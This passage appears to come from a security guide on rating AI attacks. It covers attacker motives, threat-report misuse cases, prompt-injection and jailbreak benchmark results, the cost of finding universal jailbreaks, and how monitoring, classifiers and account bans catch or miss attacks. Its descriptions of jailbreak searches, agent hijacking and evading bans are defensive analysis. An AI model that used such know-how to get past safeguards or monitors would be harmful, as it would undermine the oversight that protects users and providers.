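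Language models may change this, because they can do the work that each victim requires. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a 2025 extortion campaign in which the criminal let Anthropic's model Claude choose which data to steal and had it analyse the victims' financial records to set the ransoms. The same Anthropic threat report (2025) includes a fraud case in which an attacker used a model to sort through data taken by password-stealing programs and build profiles of the victims. Herley considered these steps the hardest to do cheaply.

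Because of these few cases, a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a finding for taking too much work per victim to exploit until someone has checked whether a model could do that work. In case B, for example, a model could read the stolen files. The cases are too few to show that such attacks are now profitable on average.

### Who attacks, and for what

The calculation needs an attacker, because the same result is worth different amounts to different people. Six types cover most reports.

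| Attacker | What they want | What would put them off |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Sales, or a rival's technology | Fines, bad publicity, removal from search results |
| Criminals | Money | Arrest, poor returns |
| States | Secrets, influence, control of their own population | Exposure, retaliation |
| Ideologues | Attention, or damage to an opponent | Nobody noticing |
| Hobbyists | Amusement, knowledge, status | Effort, boredom |
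| Paid researchers | Bounties, reputation | Companies that reject reports or pay little |

The businesses in Microsoft's study of planted recommendations wanted sales, but other attackers want technology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese AI companies it accuses of copying its models. Anthropic competes with both, so its accusation is evidence of a plausible motive more than proof of what the two companies did.

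Some of the criminals on record have little technical ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Selling tools to other criminals leaves the hardest part of the business, finding victims and collecting the money, to the buyers. The fraud cases from the same year include a chatbot for romance scams and a shop for stolen card details.

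States can pay for attacks that would never make a profit, and their employees have little reason to fear arrest at home. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations. Other cases in Anthropic's report involved state surveillance. Knowing which country an attack came from isn't enough to identify the motive. In 2025 Anthropic described a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a fake employee can earn wages as well as steal secrets.

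Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists politically motivated individuals alongside criminals and suspected state groups. The expected-value calculation works poorly for politically motivated individuals because nobody else can assign a monetary value to what they hope to achieve. Some may welcome a trial for the publicity. Florêncio and Herley leave revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame out of their model, so their explanation of why flaws go unused does not cover attackers with such motives.

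It is also hard to judge what hobbyists gain from an attack. The Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay made no obvious money from it. CyberScoop mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what it calls an exploit foundry, producing working attacks on software flaws. They may have done it for money, for practice or for somebody else, and knowing that they were students doesn't help a reviewer decide which.

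A bounty or prize pays researchers for the finding itself, so they don't have to find victims or turn access into money. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studies a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Most contestants were security enthusiasts. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries to the detectors but made their last submission on the final day of the 42-day contest. One person working alone took 608 queries and had finished by day 12.

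The ranking rewarded using few queries, so the winners spent time and expertise reducing the number they needed. A criminal would probably have preferred the quicker method. An attack found by a researcher is good evidence that skilled people can discover it, but weak evidence that a thief would put in the same effort. This applies to case B, which Aim Labs discovered.

An attacker's skill used to help reviewers guess what type of attacker was responsible, because states were far more skilled than lone criminals. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has concluded that AI has removed that advantage. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate the steps of an attack, not by technical skill. If that is right, a sophisticated attack no longer points to a state, and reviewers should not rule out criminals because a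 technique looks too difficult for them.

### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports are the best public record of what people try to do with AI models, but they cover only the people a company caught. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malicious software. That figure may overstate the share among all attackers, because writing malicious software may be easier to spot than other kinds of misuse.

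The same commentary points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Skilled and careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented in the data. By contrast, the individual stories in Anthropic's August 2025 report are likely to be more striking than the average attempt, because Anthropic describes them as sophisticated cases that its team had investigated deeply.

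A ban also shows what someone tried to do but not how much they earned. Investigators can often infer a motive from a ransom note, but someone testing a company's website for weaknesses might be a thief, a student or an employee. Without knowing the profits and the number of failed attempts, nobody can calculate the average return that the economic argument depends on.

Account bans don't catch attackers who need no account. In case A, the companies' customers brought the planted instructions to the assistants. A reviewer who searched a list of banned accounts for evidence of recommendation manipulation could find none and wrongly conclude that nobody had a reason to do it.

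The reports are most useful for showing that a motive exists, since one well-documented case refutes the claim that nobody would bother with an attack. Cases from a single company can't establish how common the attack is, even if there are many of them.

### Did researchers study the wrong attacks?

For years, much of the research on attacking AI systems concerned tiny changes to images. A program uses a quantity called a gradient to work out how each small change would affect the model's answer, then combines the changes that do the most damage. Hundreds of papers presented such attacks, or defences against them, as a matter of security.

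In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches alter the video to get past copyright filters, but they can crop it heavily because their viewers don't mind. Someone trying to get past both a face scanner and a guard would do better with a good disguise, which fools both, than with patterned glasses that fool only the scanner.

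Their best-known example concerns a stop sign. Researchers had warned that subtle changes to a sign could make a self-driving car miss it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues didn't deny this, but they argued that an attacker who wanted a crash could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of AI and works in any light. Reviewers can ask whether the attacker in any reported attack would have an easier way to achieve the same goal.

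Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues found that the problem persisted. They read 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real AI systems, and 27% never mentioned costs. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", although few journalists would use either term.

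Apruzzese and colleagues had better evidence from the 100 adversarial phishing pages described earlier. In 25 of these the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 blurred the logo, and in 20 cropped it. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attackers could say for certain how they made the pages.

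The sample is also limited to pages that the detector was unsure about. A very successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the analysts would never have seen that page. The study is strong evidence that crude methods are common but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

More recent work supports the complaint but doesn't add much proof. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detection systems are unrealistic because outsiders can't see the model's internal workings and usually can't send it queries. It also repeats a statement from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker evading such a system with gradients, so it shouldn't count as a second survey. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss,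 and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, an opinion piece from a security consultancy, argues that stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws still do more damage to most organisations than anything new that AI makes possible.

The complaint has held up well for attacks that depend on gradients, but it doesn't apply to every attack on AI systems. Planting an instruction on a web page takes no mathematics, and dozens of ordinary businesses have done it. The people who tried to fool ID.me's face checks had an obvious motive, since success could bring them unemployment benefits. In both cases attackers took an easy route to something they wanted, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted.

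The complaint could also go out of date. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, said in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not calculating the changes. AI models have since made building software much cheaper. Nobody has shown that criminals now use gradients, but a reviewer who ignores an attack because of its cost should recheck that cost every few months.

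### Should a rating include incentive?

Neither of the published scales for jailbreaks has an axis for motive, which is reasonable because attackers hide their motives and the motives change. A technique that a student discovers for fun may be on sale to criminals a week later. Allodi infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study what makes attackers adopt new attacks, because the factors behind their decisions were unclear and nobody had measured them. A reviewer who has only a short report and an afternoon to assess it is unlikely to learn more about an attacker's motives.

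Guesses about attackers' motives are also easy to manipulate. A company that doesn't want to fix a flaw can always claim that nobody would bother to exploit it, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.

The jailbreak scales already contain much of the calculation under other names. Ease of use and ease of discovery stand in for the effort an attack takes, and capability gain describes what the attacker receives. The scales omit the value of the result to the attacker and the penalty the attacker risks. This matters little for cyberattacks, because some people always want to break into networks and will use a technique that helps them.

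Outside cyberattacks, leaving out incentive matters a great deal. Compare planting a note that promotes a recipe site with knocking over a stop sign to cause a crash. Knocking over the sign could kill people and is at least as easy, but hardly anyone gains from a random crash, and anyone caught would face prison. The site's owner gains customers and risks almost nothing. A reviewer who looked only at harm and ease would expect knocked-over signs to be the more common problem, and couldn't explain why low-harm manipulation is so common or foresee the spread that the sellers' dilemma suggests.

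Some rating methods score motive, including one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On balance, reviewers should treat incentive as evidence about likelihood, not add it to the total as a separate score. They can record the date, who would gain, roughly how much, and which term in the calculation they are least sure of. A colleague can then challenge the estimate, which they couldn't do if the reviewer had only marked the motive as "low".

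Reviewers should raise the likelihood more readily than they lower it. If they can name someone with an obvious gain and little to fear, as in case A, that is solid evidence that people will use the attack. If they can't think of anyone, they may not know enough about potential attackers. The argument that an attack would be unprofitable also applies only to people who want money and attack in bulk. It is a good reason to delay fixing a flaw that lets thieves guess passwords one at a time, but a poor reason to delay fixing case C, where a single state or ideologue who doesn't care about profit could do enormous damage.

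Case D shows that low gain doesn't always mean low likelihood. Someone who makes a chatbot produce an insult gains only a moment's amusement and perhaps a popular screenshot. But the attack takes only a few minutes and carries almost no penalty, so many people will do it. The reviewer should expect many of these reports and still give each one a low severity.

The published jailbreak scales already include ease of use, so an incentive estimate used alongside them should leave out the effort and expense of the attack. It should cover only how much the result is worth to the attacker and what the attacker stands to lose.

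## Judging how likely an attack is to be found, used and detected

A strong incentive makes an attack worth trying, but several things still have to happen before anyone comes to harm. The likelihood is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

Likelihood = chance that someone finds it × chance that they try it × chance that it works × chance that nobody stops it in time

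Suppose a reviewer thinks an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a certain prompt injection within a year, a 60% chance of then using it and an 80% chance of getting it to work, and that defenders would miss it 25% of the time. The likelihood of a successful, undetected attack is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 6%. If somebody publishes the technique, the chance of finding it rises to nearly 100% and the likelihood nearly doubles. If instead a new filter cuts the chance that defenders miss the attack to 5%, the likelihood falls to 1.2%.

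An estimate of likelihood must specify a period and a target. The chance that an attack hits at least one customer this year can be thousands of times the chance that it hits a particular customer tomorrow. The estimate also depends on what has already happened. In case A, companies have found the technique and are using it, so the reviewer only has to estimate whether it will be used against the target in that period and whether it will be detected. In case B, researchers found the flaw first, so the reviewer also has to estimate whether an attacker would have found it.

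Tests of AI systems mostly measure whether an attack works. For example, the security company Snyk describes its attack success rates as an "empirical stand-in for likelihood" in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, but these rates don't measure whether anyone would find or use the attack. A technique that works 90% of the time but nobody knows about is less likely to cause harm than one that works 2% of the time and every spammer has.

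### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a try, ten tries succeed at least once with a probability of about 10%, and 100 tries with a probability of 63%.

An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. If an attacker sends case B's e-mail to 1,000 offices and it works on 0.2% of assistants, there is an 86% chance that at least one office leaks its files, although each office's risk is only 0.2%. The assistant's provider and one of its customers could therefore correctly record very different likelihoods for the same attack.

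The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice, so it can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for strong attacks on that model from a benchmark by the AI safety company Gray Swan.

| Tries | Measured success | Formula, at 4.7% a try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
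| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. If an attack works 10% of the time on one assistant in ten and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. But 100 tries on a randomly chosen assistant have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if the attack had a 1% success rate on every assistant.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models in competitions, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. On average, 2.8% of attempts worked. If everyone had that success rate, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries, but skill probably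 explains much of the difference.

Thousands of successful attacks may also exploit only a handful of weaknesses, if many are the same attack in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automatic attack tools, which produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. The researchers trained a separate small model on each collection to resist attacks, then tried new attacks on both models. The new attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 against the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four versions they ran.

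The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because people learn from refusals. The technology company Cisco compared single requests with conversations in which the attacker kept adapting. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate in conversations rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. However, Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in the long conversations. Where a test has measured success over many tries, a reviewer should use that figure, and otherwise use the formula.

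### Prompt injection within 15 attacks

Gray Swan launched its tracker at the start of December 2026, with a benchmark that measures how often at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks on a model succeeds. iAfrica reports the best and worst results, and *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds the figure for Kimi. The last column converts each result into a success rate per attack by assuming that the 15 attacks were independent, which is doubtful.

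| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Equivalent rate per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% |

A planted e-mail that hardly ever works on one assistant would thus almost always work on another within 15 tries, so a reviewer needs to know which model the product uses to estimate the likelihood of a prompt injection. Open-weight models were generally less resistant. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that a company that hosts its own copy of such a model depends on the model's built-in resistance.

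Protections around the model can change the result too. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an Anthropic test in which 3.7% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded when it was using a web browser. With extra safeguards that check what the model reads and review risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The reviewer should therefore prefer a test of the whole product to a test of the model alone.

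Results from different tests are hard to compare. The Space Lab also gives figures from an August Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers compromised Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Gray Swan has since released version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark, so the small gap between Opus 5 in August and Gemini 4 Argon in December may not reflect a real difference between the models. Companies' own tests differ even more. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested prompt injection in four settings, that OpenAI and Meta had each tested it in one, and that Google had published no such test.

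### The price of finding a universal jailbreak

These success rates apply to an attacker who already has an attack to try. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it costs to find one. They tested four leading models for the non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, using 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods and another 500 put together by experts. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

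To save money, they tested each combination in stages. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They tried those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on three quarters of them.

| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Average cost of each | Found with expert guidance (of 500) |
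|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist | 0 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the whole random search on Grok cost about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may have been near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of stopping at the first success, correcting for near-duplicates. Depending on the domain, this was $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Even the largest of these sums would deter hardly anyone.

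Biology was the exception, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The paper doesn't support this for biology, where even the experts' combinations produced no universal jailbreak on that model.

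The prices leave out the work of building the toolkit, so they are useful for comparing how hard the models are to break, but not for estimating what an ordinary criminal would pay. Skill also made a large difference. On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the experts chose. A reviewer estimating the chance of discovery should consider who is likely to be searching as well as how much they can spend.

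Some requests got harmful answers without a jailbreak. The researchers put 180 undisguised technical requests to each model ten times. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none. No model gave a harmful answer to another 180 requests with a more explicit harmful purpose, even when the requests were repeated.

### What a failed search does not prove

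The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate, since nobody found a jailbreak at that price. If three in every 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, testing 1,000 would reveal at least one about 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks are rarer than that, and that someone choosing at random would have to test more than 330 combinations on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the minimum price.

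Timm and colleagues give the same minimum, $14,200, for every model and domain where their search found nothing. That figure reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguards, so one of the two unbroken models could be far stronger than the other and the results would not show it.

The estimate also applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful but also more complicated and expensive. Their automatic grader missed about 24% of the answers that human experts judged to be successful jailbreaks, so the search may have overlooked some attacks that worked.

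Other evidence suggests that leaving out adaptive attacks matters. In the research on repeated prompt injections that Help Net Security describes, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on specially trained assistants. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of difficult tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how much adapting helps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reached a similar view from its own experiments and recommends adapting tests of planted instructions to the system being tested.

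A failed search is still useful evidence about casual attackers. For case C, the universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, a reviewer could reasonably assume in July that many people could find one for Grok 4.5 and few could find one for Claude Fable 5. But someone refused by Claude may try Grok next, so a low likelihood for one company's model doesn't mean the attacker won't get help.

### How software security predicts use

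Attackers may never use a weakness, even if it is easy to find and works well. Defenders of ordinary software have long records of which flaws attackers use, and they have built three tools from those records.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. It is run by FIRST, the association that owns CVSS. A statistical model learns from past attacks which features of a flaw tend to precede exploitation, such as the type of product and whether attack code is public, and updates its estimates every day. A flaw can have a very high CVSS score and an EPSS probability below 1%, because EPSS does not consider how much damage an attack would do. If an organisation has 200 flaws at 1% each, and the flaws are independent, there is an 87% chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one of them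 in the next 30 days, whether at that organisation or elsewhere.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, the flaw has a CVE number and there is a clear way to deal with it. US federal agencies must then act on it by a deadline. A listing shows that attackers are willing to use a flaw, though they may also have used unlisted flaws without being noticed.

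Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a score with a series of questions. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it, and CISA uses its own version. The reviewer records whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, attack code is public, or neither, and whether an attacker could automate the attack. The other questions are how much control the attacker would gain and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to acting immediately.

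SSVC is the easiest of the three to adapt to AI because a reviewer can answer its questions without a large set of past cases. The other two need data that hardly exists for attacks on AI. In case A, companies already use the technique and ready-made tools automate it, so the answers to SSVC's first two questions are clear.

Attacks on AI systems lack a common naming system. A CVE number lets different organisations record attacks on the same flaw, but a jailbreak normally has no such number, and it is often unclear whether two prompts use the same technique. If every rewording counted separately, a few popular techniques would dominate the data. EchoLeak, the flaw behind case B, has a CVE number, but the sensors that supply EPSS with evidence mainly detect attacks on conventional software and could easily miss an ordinary-looking e-mail written for an AI assistant.

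There is no shared record of which attacks on AI systems have been used. Each provider keeps its own logs, which contain private conversations, and publishes only selected cases. Training a statistical model to predict exploitation also requires examples of known weaknesses that nobody exploited, and threat reports contain few of these.

The target also changes. A given version of a program keeps the same flaw until someone installs an update, but a provider can alter a model or its filters overnight without telling anyone. Records of last month's attacks may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. To build an AI equivalent of EPSS, providers would have to agree on names for techniques and share dated counts of attempts and successes for each model version.

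### Who notices an attack

Detection reduces the likelihood of harm only if it comes in time to stop the attack. Each observer's chance of noticing an attack depends mostly on what they can see.

| Attack | Provider or developer | Victim | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak on a monitored service | Can inspect the requests and answers, and close the account | May notice the resulting cyberattack but not the use of AI | Can test whether the technique works, but cannot see who uses it |
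| The same request to a downloaded model | Sees nothing if the attacker runs the model privately | As above | Can study the model freely, but cannot see private use |
| Biased recommendation | Can search stored notes and logs if it knows what to look for | Sees an ordinary answer | Can compare answers and find planted text on public pages |

On a monitored service, the provider can block harmful requests using classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless. Timm and colleagues found that services differed greatly in how often they blocked undisguised harmful requests before the model produced any answer. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them, while Gemini's blocked nearly all the biological ones and almost none of the others. Undisguised requests are easier to recognise than jailbreaks, which aim to make a harmful request look innocent. A service that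 blocks few requests can still be safe if the model itself refuses them, but each blocked request gives the provider something to investigate.

Monitoring also limits how often someone can try. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success (p), and each failure carries a 5% chance that the provider closes the account (d):

Chance of success before the account closes = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

This comes to about 17%, compared with 63% for someone who can make 100 tries undisturbed. But if the attacker can open five accounts, the chance rises to about 60%. Closing accounts is a good defence only if new ones are hard to get or the provider recognises a returning attacker.

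With a downloaded model, d is zero. The attacker can also remove the safeguards, so the chance of eventually getting an answer may be close to 100%. Detection can only come later, when the attacker does something in the world, such as entering a company's network. The network's defenders may then stop the attack without learning that a model helped plan it.

More sensitive classifiers catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. If the provider's staff can investigate just 200 alarms, chosen at random, they will find about 17 of the 100 malicious conversations. A reviewer who used the classifier's 90% as the chance of detection would greatly overstate that chance.

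Victims often don't notice attacks. If an AI agent sends out a private file but still delivers the summary its user asked for, the user has no reason to suspect a problem. Gray Swan ran a competition to test whether people could hijack an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and some attacks succeeded against every model.

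Outside researchers, such as those who found EchoLeak, are better at showing that an attack is possible than at counting how often it happens, because they can't read most users' conversations with AI systems.

### How counting detected cases skews the estimate

The number of known cases depends on both how often an attack happens and how often somebody notices it, so it can be a misleading measure of how common the attack is.

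| Attack | Real cases | Share detected | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak on a monitored service | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Biased recommendation | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

The jailbreak looks five times as common as the biased recommendation but is actually a tenth as common. Dividing each count by the share of cases detected would correct this, but that share is rarely known, and errors in estimating it matter most when it is small. If the true share for recommendations were 0.5% instead of 1%, the 100 known cases would imply 20,000 real ones instead of 10,000.

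A lack of known cases can be just as hard to interpret. If each use of an attack has a 1% chance of being detected, 50 uses would all go unnoticed about 60% of the time. If the chance is 90%, two uses would both go unnoticed only 1% of the time. A lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that nobody is using a jailbreak on a closely monitored service, but almost no evidence about attacks involving biased recommendations or downloaded models.

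Providers can estimate what share of attacks they detect by planting harmless imitations in their own systems and counting how many their staff and classifiers find. If they find 30 out of 100, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate of the detection rate for similar attacks. The rate for real attacks is probably lower, because testers can imitate only attacks they have thought of.

Two observers who search separately can also estimate how many cases they both missed. Suppose a provider finds 60 planted notes, outside researchers find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider found 12 of the researchers' 40 notes, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the planted notes, there are about 200 in total, and both searches missed about 112. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same conspicuous notes, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

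Trends in reported attacks can mislead for the same reason. If a provider improves its classifier and detects 60% of attacks instead of 20%, the number of known cases triples even if attackers haven't changed anything. The most recent months can also show fewer cases because investigators haven't finished reviewing them. A reviewer should check whether the provider has changed how it looks for attacks before raising the likelihood because reports have increased. The reviewer should also treat any count without a detection rate as a minimum.

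## Combining harm, incentive and likelihood into one rating

Deciding which attack to deal with first requires a rule for combining each attack's estimated harm and likelihood into one rating. The choice of rule can change the order of the attacks even when everyone agrees on the estimates.

Two invented flaws each have a harm score and a likelihood score, both on a scale from 0 to 9. The "rare disaster" scores 9 for harm and 1 for likelihood. The "everyday problem" scores 5 for both.

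| Rule | Rare disaster | Everyday problem | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Weight harm at 70% and likelihood at 30% | 6.6 | 5 | Rare disaster |
| Multiply the scores | 9 | 25 | Everyday problem |
| Sort both into low, medium and high bands and look up a grid | Medium | Medium | Neither |
| Use the grid, but never rate harm of 9 below High | High | Medium | Rare disaster |

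### When to add and when to multiply

Multiplying the scores gives an attack that nobody will ever attempt a rating of zero, which is correct because it will do no damage. Adding them can rank that attack above one that happens every week, because a high harm score can offset a likelihood of zero.

Multiplying scores makes sense only when they are real quantities, such as probabilities and dollars. Most scores are just ranks. A likelihood score of 4 means more likely than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely, so the product of two such scores doesn't measure expected harm.

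Adding scores is the right rule if each extra point multiplies the quantity being scored by the same amount. Suppose each point means a tenfold increase. An attack that causes a $1,000 loss each time it succeeds then scores 3 for harm (10³), and if it succeeds 100 times a year, it scores 2 for frequency (10²). The scores add up to 5, which matches the yearly loss of $100,000 (10⁵). Anthropic adds the four scores on its draft jailbreak scale, which makes most sense if each point multiplies the danger by a similar amount.

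A floor keeps a rating from falling below a set level, and a ceiling keeps it from rising above one. The Frontier Model Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling, according to Tom's Hardware. Such limits suit a factor that no other factor can offset, such as a risk of death. But a small difference near the limit can change the rating far too much. In the example above, the floor applies to a flaw that scores 9 for harm but not to one that scores 8, which is nearly as bad.

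### How weights change a score

A weighted sum lets the designer of a scale decide how much each factor counts. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 this way:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. "Vendors" is the share of the tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and "models" is the share of individual models. "Subjects" is the share of forbidden topics it unlocks, and "fidelity" is the average quality of the answers. Vendors count for more than models because defeating several companies' safeguards is harder than defeating several models from one company.

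In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers average 80% for quality. The four terms are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, and multiplying their sum by 10 gives a score of 6.95.

Reach makes up 70% of the formula, so a jailbreak that worked on every model and subject but produced only nonsense would score 7.0, slightly more than the one in the example. With the same five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that got perfect answers from a single model on a single subject would score 3.65. 0DIN guards against the most extreme cases by setting a minimum output quality, separate from the formula, that a jailbreak must meet to be accepted for a bounty.

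The score also depends on how many models 0DIN chooses to count. 0DIN's blog post presenting the formula, *Quantifying the Unruly*, capped the number at 10, while the current page caps it at 31. The jailbreak in the example would score 6.24 if its seven models were counted out of 31.

The formula omits attacker incentive, how easily someone could find the jailbreak, and how soon anyone would notice its use. It also gives every subject equal weight, so a jailbreak that reproduces a copyrighted novel can score as high as one that gives help with a weapon. The score is a reasonable measure of how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards, but a reviewer assessing risk also has to consider the omitted factors and how harmful each subject is.

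Weights can also set how much each kind of evidence counts. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes how OWASP ranked the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight, and data from 6,639 real incidents influenced the remaining 25%. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, and it rose two places.

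Prompt injection stayed first despite having few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, although low use or poor detection would produce the same count. Anyone rating an attack therefore has to decide whether the likelihood assumes that today's defences stay in place. They need the likelihood with the defences working to decide what to repair next, and the likelihood without a filter to decide whether to keep paying for it.

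### OWASP's method, applied to case A

OWASP also publishes a general method for rating software flaws, the Risk Rating Methodology, which includes the attacker's motive. The reviewer chooses a group of possible attackers, scores eight likelihood factors and averages the scores. The table gives OWASP's options and one reasonable set of scores for case A, the planted recommendation.

| Likelihood factor | OWASP's options | Case A |
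|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | None 1; some 3; advanced computer user 5; network and programming skills 6; security penetration skills 9 | 1 |
| Motive | Low or no reward 1; possible reward 4; high reward 9 | 4 |
| Opportunity | Needs full access or expensive resources 0; special access 4; some access 7; no access 9 | 9 |
| Size of the group | Developers or system administrators 2; intranet users 4; partners 5; authenticated users 6; anonymous internet users 9 | 9 |
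| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1; difficult 3; easy 7; automated tools available 9 | 9 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1; difficult 3; easy 5; automated tools available 9 | 9 |
| Awareness | Unknown 1; hidden 4; obvious 6; public knowledge 9 | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection 1; logged and reviewed 3; logged without review 8; not logged 9 | 8 |
| Average | | 7.25 |

Four further factors measure the impact on the business that runs the application.

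| Business impact factor | OWASP's options | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the repair 1; minor effect on annual profit 3; significant effect 7; bankruptcy 9 | 1 |
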